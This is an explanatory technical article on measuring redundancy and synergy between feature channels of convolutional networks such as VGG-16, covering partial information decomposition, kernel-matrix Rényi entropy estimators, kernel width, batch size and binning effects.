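# Synergy and redundancy between feature channels in convolutional networks

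## Channels, mutual information, and the meaning of redundancy and synergy

Convolutional neural networks are machine-learning models for data arranged in a grid, especially images. They pass an image through a stack of layers, most of which produce many grids of numbers, called feature maps or channels. Two channels in the same layer may carry the same information, so that either would be enough alone, which is called redundancy. They may also jointly carry information that neither carries alone, which is called synergy. Researchers measure both with information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. These measurements are relevant to interpreting a trained network and to deciding how much of it can be deleted.

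### What a channel is

A colour image enters the network as three grids, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. Each filter covers a patch of the image, often three pixels by three, across all the incoming grids. The layer multiplies each number in the patch by the matching weight, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the sum into a new grid at the patch's position. It repeats this at every position with the same weights. Another step, usually the rectifier (ReLU), then replaces negative sums with zero. The finished grid shows where, and how strongly, one pattern occurs in the image. Training sets the weights, and ordinary training doesn't stop two filters from ending up nearly alike.

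A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels for each image, and each filter in the next layer takes all 64 as input. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory* (Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats a layer with C filters as C separate sources of information about the image.

VGG-16, which recurs throughout this literature, shows the scale of the problem. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested how depth alone affects accuracy by keeping every filter at three by three and adding layers. Their networks took first place in localisation and second in classification at that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest on photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG-16 has 16 layers of weights, of which 13 are convolutional and arranged in five blocks. After each block, max-pooling keeps only the largest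 number in every two-by-two square, which halves the height and width of each grid.

| Block | Convolutional layers | Channels in each layer | Size of each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 |

Three fully connected layers follow, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. Each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and the last layer has one unit per class. The whole network has 138 million parameters. Its convolutional layers produce 4,224 channels in total, and a single layer of 512 channels contains 130,816 pairs, any of which might be redundant or synergistic. The table gives sizes for the original 224-pixel images; smaller images produce smaller grids but the same number of channels.

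### Entropy, mutual information, joint information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at it. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. The label of an image drawn evenly from 1,000 classes has just under 10 bits.

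Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty when someone learns the value of a second variable:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information also equals the sum of the two separate entropies minus H(X, Y), the entropy of X and Y taken together as one variable. Suppose half the images show cats and half show dogs, and a binary channel matches the label for 90% of the images in each class. Knowing the channel's value reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the channel carries 0.53 bits about the label. A channel that never matched the label would carry the full bit, because reversing its value would always give the correct label.

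Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, contrast this with ordinary correlation, which detects linear or roughly monotonic relationships and can miss others. However, mutual information measures what an ideal decoder could extract from a channel. The next layer of the network may not extract it, and only an intervention on the network can show whether it does.

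For several channels at once there is the joint information, the mutual information between a target T and the channels taken together. For two channels C₁ and C₂ it is

I(T; C₁, C₂) = H(T) + H(C₁, C₂) − H(T, C₁, C₂)

The target is the variable the channels are supposed to carry information about. Two channels jointly carry at least as much information about the target as either does alone, since an observer can always ignore one of them. This joint information can be smaller or larger than the sum of the information each channel carries alone.

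A real channel is a grid of numbers rather than a single on-or-off value. The grid has 196 numbers in the last block of VGG-16 and more than 50,000 in the first. Yu and colleagues treat the whole grid as one multidimensional variable. Others average each grid down to one number per image, which makes the arithmetic far easier but discards where in the image the pattern occurred. The definitions are the same either way, and single bits are enough to explain them.

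### Copies and exclusive-or

Let the target be one fair bit, and let both channels be exact copies of it. Each channel alone carries 1 bit about the target. Both together also carry 1 bit, because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty to remove. The second channel adds nothing to the first, so the information is purely redundant. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) makes the same point with two neurons that respond identically to every stimulus, and argues that under any sensible measure, the full bit should be redundant.

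Now let the two channels be independent fair bits, and let the target be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. For example, one channel could register whether the left half of an image is bright, the other whether the right half is bright, and the target could be whether the halves differ. Knowing only one channel leaves even odds on the target, while knowing both determines it. Each channel alone therefore has 0 bits of mutual information with the target, and the two together have 1 bit, all of it synergy.

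Liardi and colleagues explain synergy and redundancy using letters in the post. An encrypted letter and a second letter containing the key are synergistic, because each is useless alone but the two together are sufficient to read the message. Two letters with the same plain text are redundant, because either one is sufficient. Shannon's quantities distinguish these two extremes, but problems arise when a pair of channels contains both synergy and redundancy.

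### Three equations and four unknowns

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed to split the joint information of two sources into four parts, none of them negative. There is the redundancy R, which each channel supplies on its own. There is unique information U₁, which the first channel supplies and the second does not, and likewise U₂. What remains is the synergy S. Their framework has the name partial information decomposition, or PID. For two channels it comes down to three equations:

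I(T; C₁) = R + U₁

I(T; C₂) = R + U₂

I(T; C₁, C₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which can in principle come from data. The right-hand sides hold four unknowns. Three equations cannot fix four unknowns, as Yu and colleagues note when they apply the scheme to channels. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third cancels both unique terms:

I(T; C₁) + I(T; C₂) − I(T; C₁, C₂) = R − S

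So the classical quantities determine only redundancy minus synergy, called the redundancy-synergy trade-off, and not either one alone. The trade-off is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the two copies and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for exclusive-or.

Since no part may be negative, R is at most the smaller of the two single informations and at least the trade-off (or zero, if the trade-off is negative). The textbook examples are unambiguous because these two limits coincide. For the two copies, both limits equal 1, so R must be 1 and S must be 0. For exclusive-or, both limits equal 0, so the whole bit must be synergy.

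In other cases, the same three measurements are compatible with different amounts of redundant, unique and synergistic information. Suppose the target consists of two independent fair bits, A and B. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) describes an arrangement in which the first channel carries A and the second carries B. Each channel supplies 1 bit about the target and the pair supplies 2, all of which is naturally read as unique. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) describes another, in which both channels carry A and each also carries a random bit, with the exclusive-or of the two random bits equal to B. Each channel still supplies 1 bit and the pair 2, but the natural reading is one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information. The trade-off between synergy and redundancy is zero in both arrangements. A researcher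 with only these measurements could not tell them apart.

Redundancy and synergy also occur together in ordinary settings. Williams and Beer work through a target with three equally likely values, say cat, dog and horse. One channel is on only for horses and the other only for dogs. Each carries about 0.92 bits about the animal, and together they identify it completely, for 1.58 bits. The trade-off is therefore about +0.25, which looks like mild redundancy. The inequalities allow R to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.92. Under Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy, R is about 0.58 bits, with a third of a bit unique to each channel and another third of a bit of synergy. Here synergy means that only someone who sees both channels can be sure the animal is a cat. Calling the channels redundant because the trade-off is +0.25 would miss this. Williams and Beer also give an example with half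 a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy, where the trade-off is exactly zero.

*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* explains that defining any one of the parts is enough for the equations to determine the rest. That definition is the missing fourth condition, and it has to come from outside Shannon's theory, usually as a rule for how much redundancy a pair has. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals and find no consensus.

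### Where the quantities came from

The difference between synergy and redundancy is a much older measure than PID. William McGill introduced it in 1954 as interaction information, and Anthony Bell returned to it in 2003 as co-information. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) describes both as measures that quantified synergy and redundancy together. The sign convention varies between works. That paper defines co-information as redundancy minus synergy, while Williams and Beer write interaction information as synergy minus redundancy, so a positive value means more redundancy than synergy in the first case and the opposite in the second.

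Neuroscientists gave the quantity its present use when they asked whether nerve cells, or successive impulses from one cell, carry independent information about a stimulus. In *Synergy in a Neural Code*, Brenner, Strong and colleagues (2000) recorded from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly's visual system, while showing the fly the same ten-second stimulus 360 times. They used the repetitions to measure how precisely the stimulus controlled the timing of single impulses and of pairs separated by a given gap. Two impulses close together carried far more than twice the information of one. The method also applies to impulses from different cells.

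For pairs of cells, Gawne and Richmond in 1993 and Schneidman, Bialek and Berry in 2003 defined synergy as the joint information minus the sum of the single informations, which is the trade-off with its sign reversed. Williams and Beer objected that this single signed number confounds synergy and redundancy, which can occur together. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* applies their framework to all pairs of recorded neurons in mice running through a maze. It also lists wiring that could produce each pattern. Two neurons would show high redundancy if they respond to the same outside variable or excite one another, and high synergy if they have dissimilar responses or inhibit one another. Channels within a convolutional layer do not excite or inhibit one another, so only the part about similar or dissimilar responses carries over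 directly.

### Redundant about what

These quantities are defined only relative to a chosen target. Williams and Beer stress that the decomposition is not symmetric. In their three-animal example, the two channels have a third of a bit of synergy about the animal. If the first channel is the target instead, with the animal and the second channel as sources, the synergy is zero because the animal alone determines the first channel's value.

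For convolutional networks, the usual targets are the input image, the class label and the network's output margin, which is the score the network gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other. Peer overlap, the statistical dependence between two channels of the same layer, has no target. Papers use the word "redundant" for all of these, which is why Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) call the term "overloaded" in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*.

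A toy collection of four equally common images shows how the claims differ. Each image shows a cat or a dog, on grass or on a sofa, and the label is the animal. The numbers below are in bits.

| What the two channels carry | Peer overlap | Trade-off about the image | Trade-off about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both carry the animal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both carry the background | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One carries the background; the other is the exclusive-or of background and animal | 0 | 0 | −1 |

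In the middle row, the channels are perfect duplicates, so they are fully redundant about the image. They are not redundant about the label, because neither has any information about it. In the bottom row, the channels are statistically independent, and each supplies a separate bit about the image. The label is the exclusive-or of the two channels. A paper would therefore find no net synergy if it measured this pair against the image, but only synergy if it measured the pair against the label.

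The columns for peer overlap and for the image agree in every row, and there is a reason for it. The trade-off also equals

R − S = I(C₁; C₂) − I(C₁; C₂ | T)

where the last term is the dependence between the channels that remains once the target is known. A trained network normally runs as a fixed function of its input, so the image determines both channels completely and the last term is zero. For channels with finitely many values, then, the exact trade-off about the image is just the mutual information between the two channels, and it can never be negative. With the label as target the last term need not vanish, since images of the same class still differ.

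That link concerns the difference R − S, and redundancy itself may be larger than this difference, so the two claims are not interchangeable. The published measurements also differ. Yu and colleagues compare whole grids against whole images. Safaai and colleagues compute overlap from the correlation between two channels, treating each position in the grid as a separate sample, so their measure detects only linear dependence at matching positions.

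Safaai and colleagues measured how closely overlap between channels tracks redundancy about the task in three trained networks, including VGG-16. They trained the networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used the output margin as the target. The rank correlation between a channel's peer overlap and its redundancy about the margin was about 0.05. The correlation is low partly because their definition of redundancy depends only on what each channel in a pair carries about the margin by itself, and ignores any correlation between the two channels. The figure is therefore weaker evidence about networks than it looks, but it is still a good reason not to use one measure in place of the other.

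Neuroscience has the same ambiguity. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* measures redundancy and synergy in the information that brain signals carry about a stimulus the experimenters controlled. It distinguishes these measurements from studies of redundancy and synergy between brain regions at rest, where there is no outside stimulus for the signals to carry information about.

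### What depends on the answer

People who interpret networks often study a layer one channel at a time, finding the images that activate each channel most strongly or scoring how well it predicts the class. This approach misses synergy. In an exclusive-or pair, each channel alone has zero information about the label, so a ranking of single channels would put both at the bottom with the useless ones. Anyone who trusted the ranking might then remove the only two channels that together determine the label.

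Redundancy matters because a network with two channels that duplicate each other might perform nearly as well with only one, and with less computation. Removing channels is called pruning. Yu and colleagues offer their measurements partly as a guide to pruning and to choosing the number of layers and of filters per layer.

Safaai and colleagues argue that the usual scores are unsuited to pruning decisions, which should depend on whether the rest of the layer can make up for the missing channel. A channel's information about the label, however well measured, does not show this. Removing a highly predictive channel may do little harm if several others in the layer carry overlapping information, while removing a less predictive one may do a lot of harm because no other channel covers its role.

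## Estimating joint information from kernel matrices

The formulas for entropy and mutual information require probabilities, which are unknown for a channel's values. A 28 by 28 grid holds 784 numbers. In a batch of 128 images hardly any grid occurs twice, so counting how often each one occurs doesn't help, and fitting a smooth distribution in 784 dimensions would take far more images than anyone has. Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, computed an entropy without estimating the distribution, using a table of how similar the samples in a batch are to one another. Yu, Sánchez Giraldo and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate Extension of Matrix-based Rényi's α-order Entropy Functional*, extended the method from two variables to any number, as a layer with many channels requires. All the channel measurements in *Understanding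 Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory* use this extended method.

### From similarities to an entropy

Take a batch of n images, pass it through the network and keep the n grids that one channel produces. Write each grid out as a single long vector, xᵢ for image i. The Gaussian kernel then gives every pair of images a similarity, as far as this channel is concerned:

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

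Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors and σ is the kernel width. Identical grids have similarity 1. The similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, and σ sets how fast it falls.

These similarities fill an n by n table, the kernel matrix K. Dividing every entry by n gives a matrix A whose diagonal entries are all 1/n, so that its trace, the sum of the diagonal, is 1. (For kernels that do not already have ones on the diagonal, the general rule is Aᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ / n√(KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ).)

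An n by n matrix of this kind has n eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, which describe how the similarities are organised. Roughly, each distinct group of similar images contributes one large eigenvalue. None of them is negative and they add up to the trace, so they have the form of a probability distribution. The estimator treats them as one:

S_α(A) = (1 / (1 − α)) log₂(λ₁^α + … + λₙ^α)

This is Alfréd Rényi's 1961 entropy formula with eigenvalues in place of probabilities. As α tends to 1, it becomes −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ, which has the same form as Shannon entropy.

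A channel that responds identically to every image has one eigenvalue of 1 and an entropy of zero. If the channel makes every image look completely different from the others, all the eigenvalues are 1/n and the entropy is at its maximum of log₂ n, which is 7 bits for 128 images. Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019) work out a case in between in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*. If images of the same class have similarity 1, images of different classes have similarity 0, and there are ten equally common classes, then ten eigenvalues equal 1/10 and the entropy is log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits, which is exactly the Shannon entropy of the label. So the estimator measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many distinguishable groups the batch falls into.

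### Joint entropy and its bounds

For several channels at once, the method multiplies their matrices entry by entry (written ∘) and rescales the result to trace 1:

S_α(A₁, …, A_C) = S_α(A₁ ∘ … ∘ A_C / tr(A₁ ∘ … ∘ A_C))

Two images stay similar in the product only if every channel finds them similar. If one channel confuses them and another separates them, the pair of channels separates them. With B as the kernel matrix of the target, which may be the input images or the labels, the joint information follows the same pattern as Shannon's:

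I_α(B; A₁, …, A_C) = S_α(B) + S_α(A₁, …, A_C) − S_α(A₁, …, A_C, B)

One channel at a time, this formula gives the single informations. Applied to two, it gives the third quantity that the redundancy-synergy trade-off needs.

Yu and colleagues justify the definition with two inequalities:

max[S_α(A₁), …, S_α(A_C)] ≤ S_α(A₁, …, A_C) ≤ S_α(A₁) + … + S_α(A_C)

The lower bound means that adding another channel never makes the images harder to tell apart, and it holds for every positive α. The upper bound keeps the mutual information between two variables from going negative, but it is less certain than the literature suggests. In their proof, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues check two extreme matrices, one in which all images are alike and one in which all differ, and infer that the bound holds for the others. Skean, Hoyos Osorio and colleagues (2023) repeat in *DiME* that the bound holds when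 α is not 1. But *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) gives a family of distributions for which ordinary Rényi entropy violates the corresponding inequality at any order other than 1, and these counterexamples carry over to kernel matrices.

The mutual information estimated from kernel matrices can be negative, even in an example with only four images. One channel is on only for the fourth image and another only for the third, and the kernel is so narrow that on and off have almost no similarity. Each channel's kernel matrix, normalized to unit trace, then has nonzero eigenvalues of about 3/4 and 1/4, and the normalized elementwise product of the two matrices has about 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. At α = 2, the two channels' entropies add up to 1.36 bits but their joint entropy is 1.42 bits, so the estimated mutual information is −0.06 bits. At α = 1.01, it is +0.12 bits.

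For synergy, it is just as important that adding a second channel never lowers the information about the target. That requires a stronger inequality, which also holds at α = 1. For quantum states, whose entropies have the same formula, *The structure of Renyi entropic inequalities* (2012) finds that no linear inequality beyond non-negativity holds when α differs from 1. Kernel matrices are a special case for which at least the lower bound still holds, but keeping α close to 1 is safer.

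### The order α

Yu and colleagues advise an α below 2, perhaps approaching 1 from above, when rare events or several separate clusters matter, and an α above 2 when the typical case matters most. They regard 2 as neutral. For channels, they set α to 1.01 to approximate Shannon entropy. *High-Order Triadic Functional Connectivity in the Brain and Beyond* (2026) also uses 1.01, for the same reason and for numerical stability. At exactly 1 the formula divides zero by zero, but one can use its limit instead, as Wickstrøm and colleagues do.

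The difference between entropy of order 1.01 and order 1 is negligible. For eigenvalues of 3/4 and 1/4, Shannon entropy (order 1) is 0.811 bits and entropy of order 1.01 is 0.810 bits. Entropy of order 2 is 0.678 bits, so results at different orders are not comparable.

However, Skean and colleagues stress that an order close to 1 does not turn the result into Shannon's mutual information. If two continuous variables are equal, their Shannon mutual information is infinite, whereas the kernel estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. *Understanding the Generalization Ability of Deep Learning Algorithms* (2023) defines this entropy for a whole population instead of a batch, and recovers Shannon's entropy only when the kernel is infinitely narrow.

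### A batch of two images

Two images have only one pairwise similarity, k. The matrix A has 1/2 on the diagonal and k/2 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. In this example, α tends to 1 and k = 0.5 for the input images and for each of two channels.

| Variables taken together | Similarity | Eigenvalues | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input, or either channel | 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.811 |
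| The input and one channel, or both channels | 0.25 | 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.954 |
| The input and both channels | 0.125 | 0.5625 and 0.4375 | 0.989 |

The mutual information between one channel and the input is the sum of their entropies minus their joint entropy, which is 0.811 + 0.811 − 0.954 = 0.67 bits. For the pair of channels, the same calculation uses the pair's joint entropy in place of the single channel's entropy and gives 0.811 + 0.954 − 0.989 = 0.78 bits. The redundancy-synergy trade-off is the sum of the two single-channel values minus the pair's value, which is 0.67 + 0.67 − 0.78 = 0.56 bits.

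The calculation is the same whether or not the two channels differ. Suppose the second is an exact copy of the first. By Shannon's definitions a copy adds no information, so the pair should still have 0.67 bits and the trade-off should also be 0.67. But the estimator adds 0.11 bits for the copy, which a partial information decomposition would have to count as unique or synergistic. This happens because multiplying the kernel matrix by itself entry by entry replaces each similarity k with k², which lowers it unless k is 0 or 1.

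For the same reason, a variable's estimated information about itself can fall short of its entropy. A channel that reproduced the input perfectly would have an estimated 0.67 bits of information about it, although the input's entropy is 0.81 bits. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues note that this quantity is at most the variable's entropy, whereas in Shannon's theory the two are equal.

### The product of many similarities

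The problem gets worse with a third and fourth channel. Each extra factor of 0.5 halves the joint similarity, and by the fifth channel the joint information is within a thousandth of a bit of the input's entropy. A similarity of 0.5 is an extreme case, but higher similarities have the same effect when there are enough channels. In the 512-channel layers of VGG-16, a similarity of 0.99 in every channel gives a joint similarity of 0.99 to the power 512, or about 0.006.

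If a channel responds almost identically to two images (k = 0.99) and their similarity at the input is 0.5, the channel's estimated information about the input is 0.04 bits. A layer of 512 exact copies of that channel is no more informative than one channel, yet its estimated joint information is 0.81 bits, which is the input's entire entropy.

The same happens in a larger batch. A batch of 128 images contains 8,128 pairs, and unless a pair looks identical in every channel, its similarity shrinks with each multiplication. The product approaches a matrix with 1/n on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Its entropy approaches log₂ n whether or not the input's matrix is included in the product, so the last two terms of the joint-information formula cancel and leave S_α(B), the entropy of the input. The result then depends on the batch and not the layer, so an untrained layer and a trained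 one would score alike. Yu and colleagues encountered this problem in VGG-16, where they report that the eigenvalues hardly change from one training epoch to the next.

Wickstrøm and colleagues give an identity that explains the problem. If all channels share one kernel width, the product of their Gaussian kernels equals a single Gaussian kernel applied to the whole layer, because multiplying exponentials adds up the squared distances. A layer with 512 channels therefore has squared distances 512 times those of a typical channel, but the kernel width is still one chosen for a single channel. To bring the layer's similarity back to 0.99, the width would have to grow by a factor of √512, about 23. At that width each channel's own similarity would be 0.99998, and a single channel would appear to carry almost no information. No single width suits both a channel and its layer, and if their widths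 differ, the inequalities that connect them are no longer guaranteed. Wickstrøm and colleagues use different widths, with one "tensor kernel" per layer and a width chosen for each layer.

Pairwise measurements multiply at most three matrices, so they avoid the worst of the saturation. They still attribute new information to a copy of a channel, though it adds none, and the size of this error depends on the kernel width.

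### Choosing the kernel width

Raising every similarity to a power has the same effect as changing σ. Doubling the width replaces k with its fourth root, and halving it replaces k with k⁴. Applied to the input and both channels in the two-image example, this gives the following values in bits:

| Kernel width | Entropy of the input | One channel about the input | Both channels about the input | Trade-off |
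|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| As before | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Halved | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Every row uses the same images and channels. Skean and colleagues prove that, in general, entropy never falls as the kernel narrows, and mutual information converges to the logarithm of the batch size. With a very wide kernel, mutual information is too small to indicate dependence. An infinitely narrow kernel recovers Shannon's entropy for a whole population, but in a finite batch its result depends only on the number of images.

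Published work sets the width in several ways. Yu and colleagues use Silverman's rule of thumb, a formula from density estimation:

σ = h × n^(−1/(4+d))

Here n is the batch size, d is the number of values in each sample, and h is a constant that Yu and colleagues choose by experiment, taking the variance of the data into account. They use h = 5 for the channels. With 128 images and grids of 100 or more values, the second factor lies between 0.95 and 1, so σ is nearly equal to the hand-picked h. Another heuristic sets σ at 10 to 20 percent of the range of distances between samples. Yu and colleagues warn that a poor choice of σ can lead to spurious conclusions.

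Wickstrøm and colleagues say that such rules often fail in high dimensions, and instead choose the width that best aligns a layer's kernel matrix with the kernel matrix of the labels. They search between a tenth and ten times the mean distance in the batch, trying up to 300 values for VGG-16, and smooth the choice over successive batches. The procedure adapts to each layer, but it has a drawback when the label is also the target, because it picks the width at which the classes stand out most and then measures how much information the layer carries about those classes.

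A fixed width also makes the estimate sensitive to scale. In a network with rectifiers, doubling a filter's weights and bias while halving the next layer's weights on that channel changes neither the network's output nor the true mutual information. But it doubles the distances between the channel's grids, which has the same effect as halving σ for that channel. An estimate that rises during training may therefore reflect larger activations rather than more information.

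Skean and colleagues correct for the effect of kernel width with a method borrowed from tests of independence. They shuffle one variable's samples to break their pairing with the other variable's, estimate the mutual information again, and subtract the average over several shuffles from the original estimate. The remaining difference cannot come from the kernel width alone. As the kernel narrows, this difference rises from near zero to a peak and then falls back, so the peak gives a natural choice of width.

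Swapping the images in the two-image batch leaves the two by two kernel matrix unchanged, so the shuffled estimate is also 0.67 bits and the difference is zero. Any channel with k = 0.5 would have scored 0.67, whether or not it was related to the input. The correction works better on larger batches, because shuffling then breaks up the pattern of similarities. Skean and colleagues tested the corrected measure on 20-dimensional Gaussian data whose true mutual information they raised in steps from 2 to 10. It distinguished the levels even with an untuned width. They compared only relative growth, because the kernel measures are on a different scale from true mutual information. Such results support ranking measurements at a fixed width, but give little reason to read the values as literal bits.

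### Batch size

Batch size limits entropy estimates to at most log₂ n, but it also affects estimates below that ceiling. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) proves that the expected entropy of a kernel matrix, in the α = 1 form, rises steadily with the number of samples. A batch of 128 images therefore understates the entropy of the full data set under the same kernel, and estimates from studies with different batch sizes are not directly comparable.

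How many samples are enough depends on the entropy's order, α. According to *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024), which studies the exponential of the same entropy as a measure of diversity, orders of 2 and above converge at a rate that does not depend on d, the dimension of the space into which the kernel maps the data. For orders from 1 up to 2, the guarantee requires a number of samples proportional to d^(2−α). At α = 1.01 this is almost proportional to d, which is infinite for a Gaussian kernel, so the guarantee gives no usable number.

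Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that the estimator suits high-dimensional data because the bound on its error does not depend on the data's dimension. At α = 1.01, however, the bound is too loose to help. It limits the error in the sum λ₁^α + … + λₙ^α, which for 128 images always lies between 0.953 and 1. If the constant in the bound is 1, the error it permits at 95% confidence is about 0.24, five times the width of that range. The estimates may still be stable in practice, but for other reasons.

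### Cost and faster approximations

Computing all the eigenvalues of an n by n matrix takes time roughly proportional to n³, so doubling the batch size makes it take about eight times as long. Gong, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Approximations for Matrix-based Rényi's Entropy*, needed 220 seconds for a single matrix of 10,000 samples. A single matrix for 128 images is quick to process, but processing many of them can be slow. With the input as target, every pair of channels in a layer needs two eigenvalue computations of its own, one with the input's matrix multiplied in and one without.

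The published speed-ups work because the entropy formula needs only the sum λ₁^α + … + λₙ^α, not the individual eigenvalues. If g is a vector of n random numbers from a standard normal distribution, the product gᵀA^αg equals that sum on average, so averaging the product over a few dozen random vectors gives a good estimate. For α = 2, computing the product takes only repeated multiplication by A. For fractional α, a polynomial approximates the power. Gong and colleagues also sort the samples into clusters and simplify the blocks of the matrix that link different clusters. With 50,000 samples, their method took under 8 minutes, compared with more than 8 hours for the exact calculation.

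*Optimal Randomized Approximations for Matrix-based Rényi's Entropy* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2022) improved the sampling by treating the largest eigenvalues separately. At α = 2 and 5,000 samples, this cut the running time from 27 seconds to 1.2, with an error of 0.1%. *Robust and Fast Measure of Information via Low-rank Representation* (2022) instead proposes a new low-rank measure, designed to run quickly and resist noise in the data.

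These methods are weakest at α = 1.01, the order that channel studies use. The formula divides by 1 − α, which multiplies any relative error in the sum by 100 at that order. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of random vectors must grow as α approaches 1, and conclude that precise approximation becomes impossible in the limit. Their experiment with VGG-16 used α = 2. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and added an information estimate to the training objective to push the network to discard irrelevant detail. The exact calculation took 1.13 hours of a 3.40-hour run, and the approximation took 0.15 hours. Test error was 5.69% with the exact version, 5.71% with the approximate one and 5.66% with the exact version at α = 1.01. Order 2 is evidently good enough as a training aid, but measuring redundancy is more demanding because mutual information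 can be negative at order 2.

### What flattening loses

The method first flattens each grid into a vector, and the kernel then uses only the distance between vectors. If a channel marks the position of a small spot with a single active number, moving the spot changes two entries of the vector by the same amounts, whether it moves by one position or to the opposite corner. Both moves therefore produce vectors at the same distance from the original, and the kernel treats them as equally different from it.

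Rearranging the positions of a grid in the same way for every image changes neither the kernel estimate nor the exact mutual information. But the exact quantity depends on the full distribution, while the estimator has only the similarities within one batch, so a poor measure of similarity makes its estimates less reliable. For example, two photographs of the same object, slightly displaced, can count as unrelated. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that flattening distorts the relationships between neighbouring pixels, and leave open how to estimate information reliably while keeping the grid intact. The tensor kernel does not solve this, because in practice its computation also flattens the layer.

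## Why estimates disagree: deterministic networks, binning and sample size

The choice of kernel width matters partly because there is no single informative value for the estimates to approach. In an ordinary trained network, the exact mutual information between the input image and a channel is either infinite or a constant that depends almost entirely on the data set. To distinguish one channel from another, a researcher has to blur the channels' values with noise, bins or a kernel, and the result depends on the amount of blur. The number of images also matters, because a small sample inflates the estimated information of a pair of channels more than that of a single channel, and the excess looks like synergy.

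### The exact answer is the same for almost every channel

Because a trained network is normally deterministic (a fixed function of its input), knowing the image X leaves no uncertainty about a channel C, and the mutual information reduces to the channel's own entropy:

I(X; C) = H(C) − H(C | X) = H(C)

If pixel values vary continuously, the channel's values usually do too, and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits. Geiger (2020) explains in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that the mutual information between the pixels and the channel is then infinite for many common activation functions.

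A researcher can avoid infinite mutual information by treating the N images of a data set as the whole population, each with probability 1/N. But almost any setting of the weights gives every image a different grid of activations in a channel, so the grid identifies the image and its entropy is log N. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a network can keep details of the input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, even where a layer has fewer units than the one before.

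For a pair of such channels, all three mutual informations equal log N:

I(X; C₁) = I(X; C₂) = I(X; C₁, C₂) = log N

The redundancy-synergy trade-off is therefore also log N. The lower and upper limits on redundancy coincide, so redundancy is exactly log N, and synergy and unique information are zero. With 10,000 images, any two such channels have 9.21 nats of redundancy about the image, whether or not the network is trained. The same problem arises with the label as target. A channel that identifies the image also identifies its label, so with ten equally common classes every pair has ln 10, or 2.30 nats, of redundancy about the label and no synergy. Averaging each grid down to one number doesn't help, because the 10,000 averages are generally all different.

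Rectifiers allow a partial exception, because images for which a channel is zero everywhere can't be told apart from that channel's output. If there are m such images among the N, the channel's entropy falls to log N − (m/N) log m. With 10,000 images, a channel that is zero everywhere for 100 of them loses 0.05 nats, while one that is zero everywhere for half of them loses 4.26. So exact values can differ between channels, but the difference mostly reflects how often each channel is zero everywhere.

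### Bins can turn synergy into redundancy

Binning divides a channel's range into intervals and records only the interval in which each value falls. Suppose two channels, each averaged to one number per image, respond to four equally common images as follows:

| Image | First channel | Second channel | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Cat |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Dog |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Dog |
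| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Cat |

With two equal bins between 0 and 1, each channel is simply low or high, and the image shows a dog exactly when the two channels differ. This is exclusive-or, the standard example of pure synergy. With ten bins, each channel separates all four images and gives the label by itself, so the information about the label is purely redundant. In bits:

| Bins | One channel about the label | Both about the label | Trade-off about the label | Trade-off about the image |
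|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +2 |

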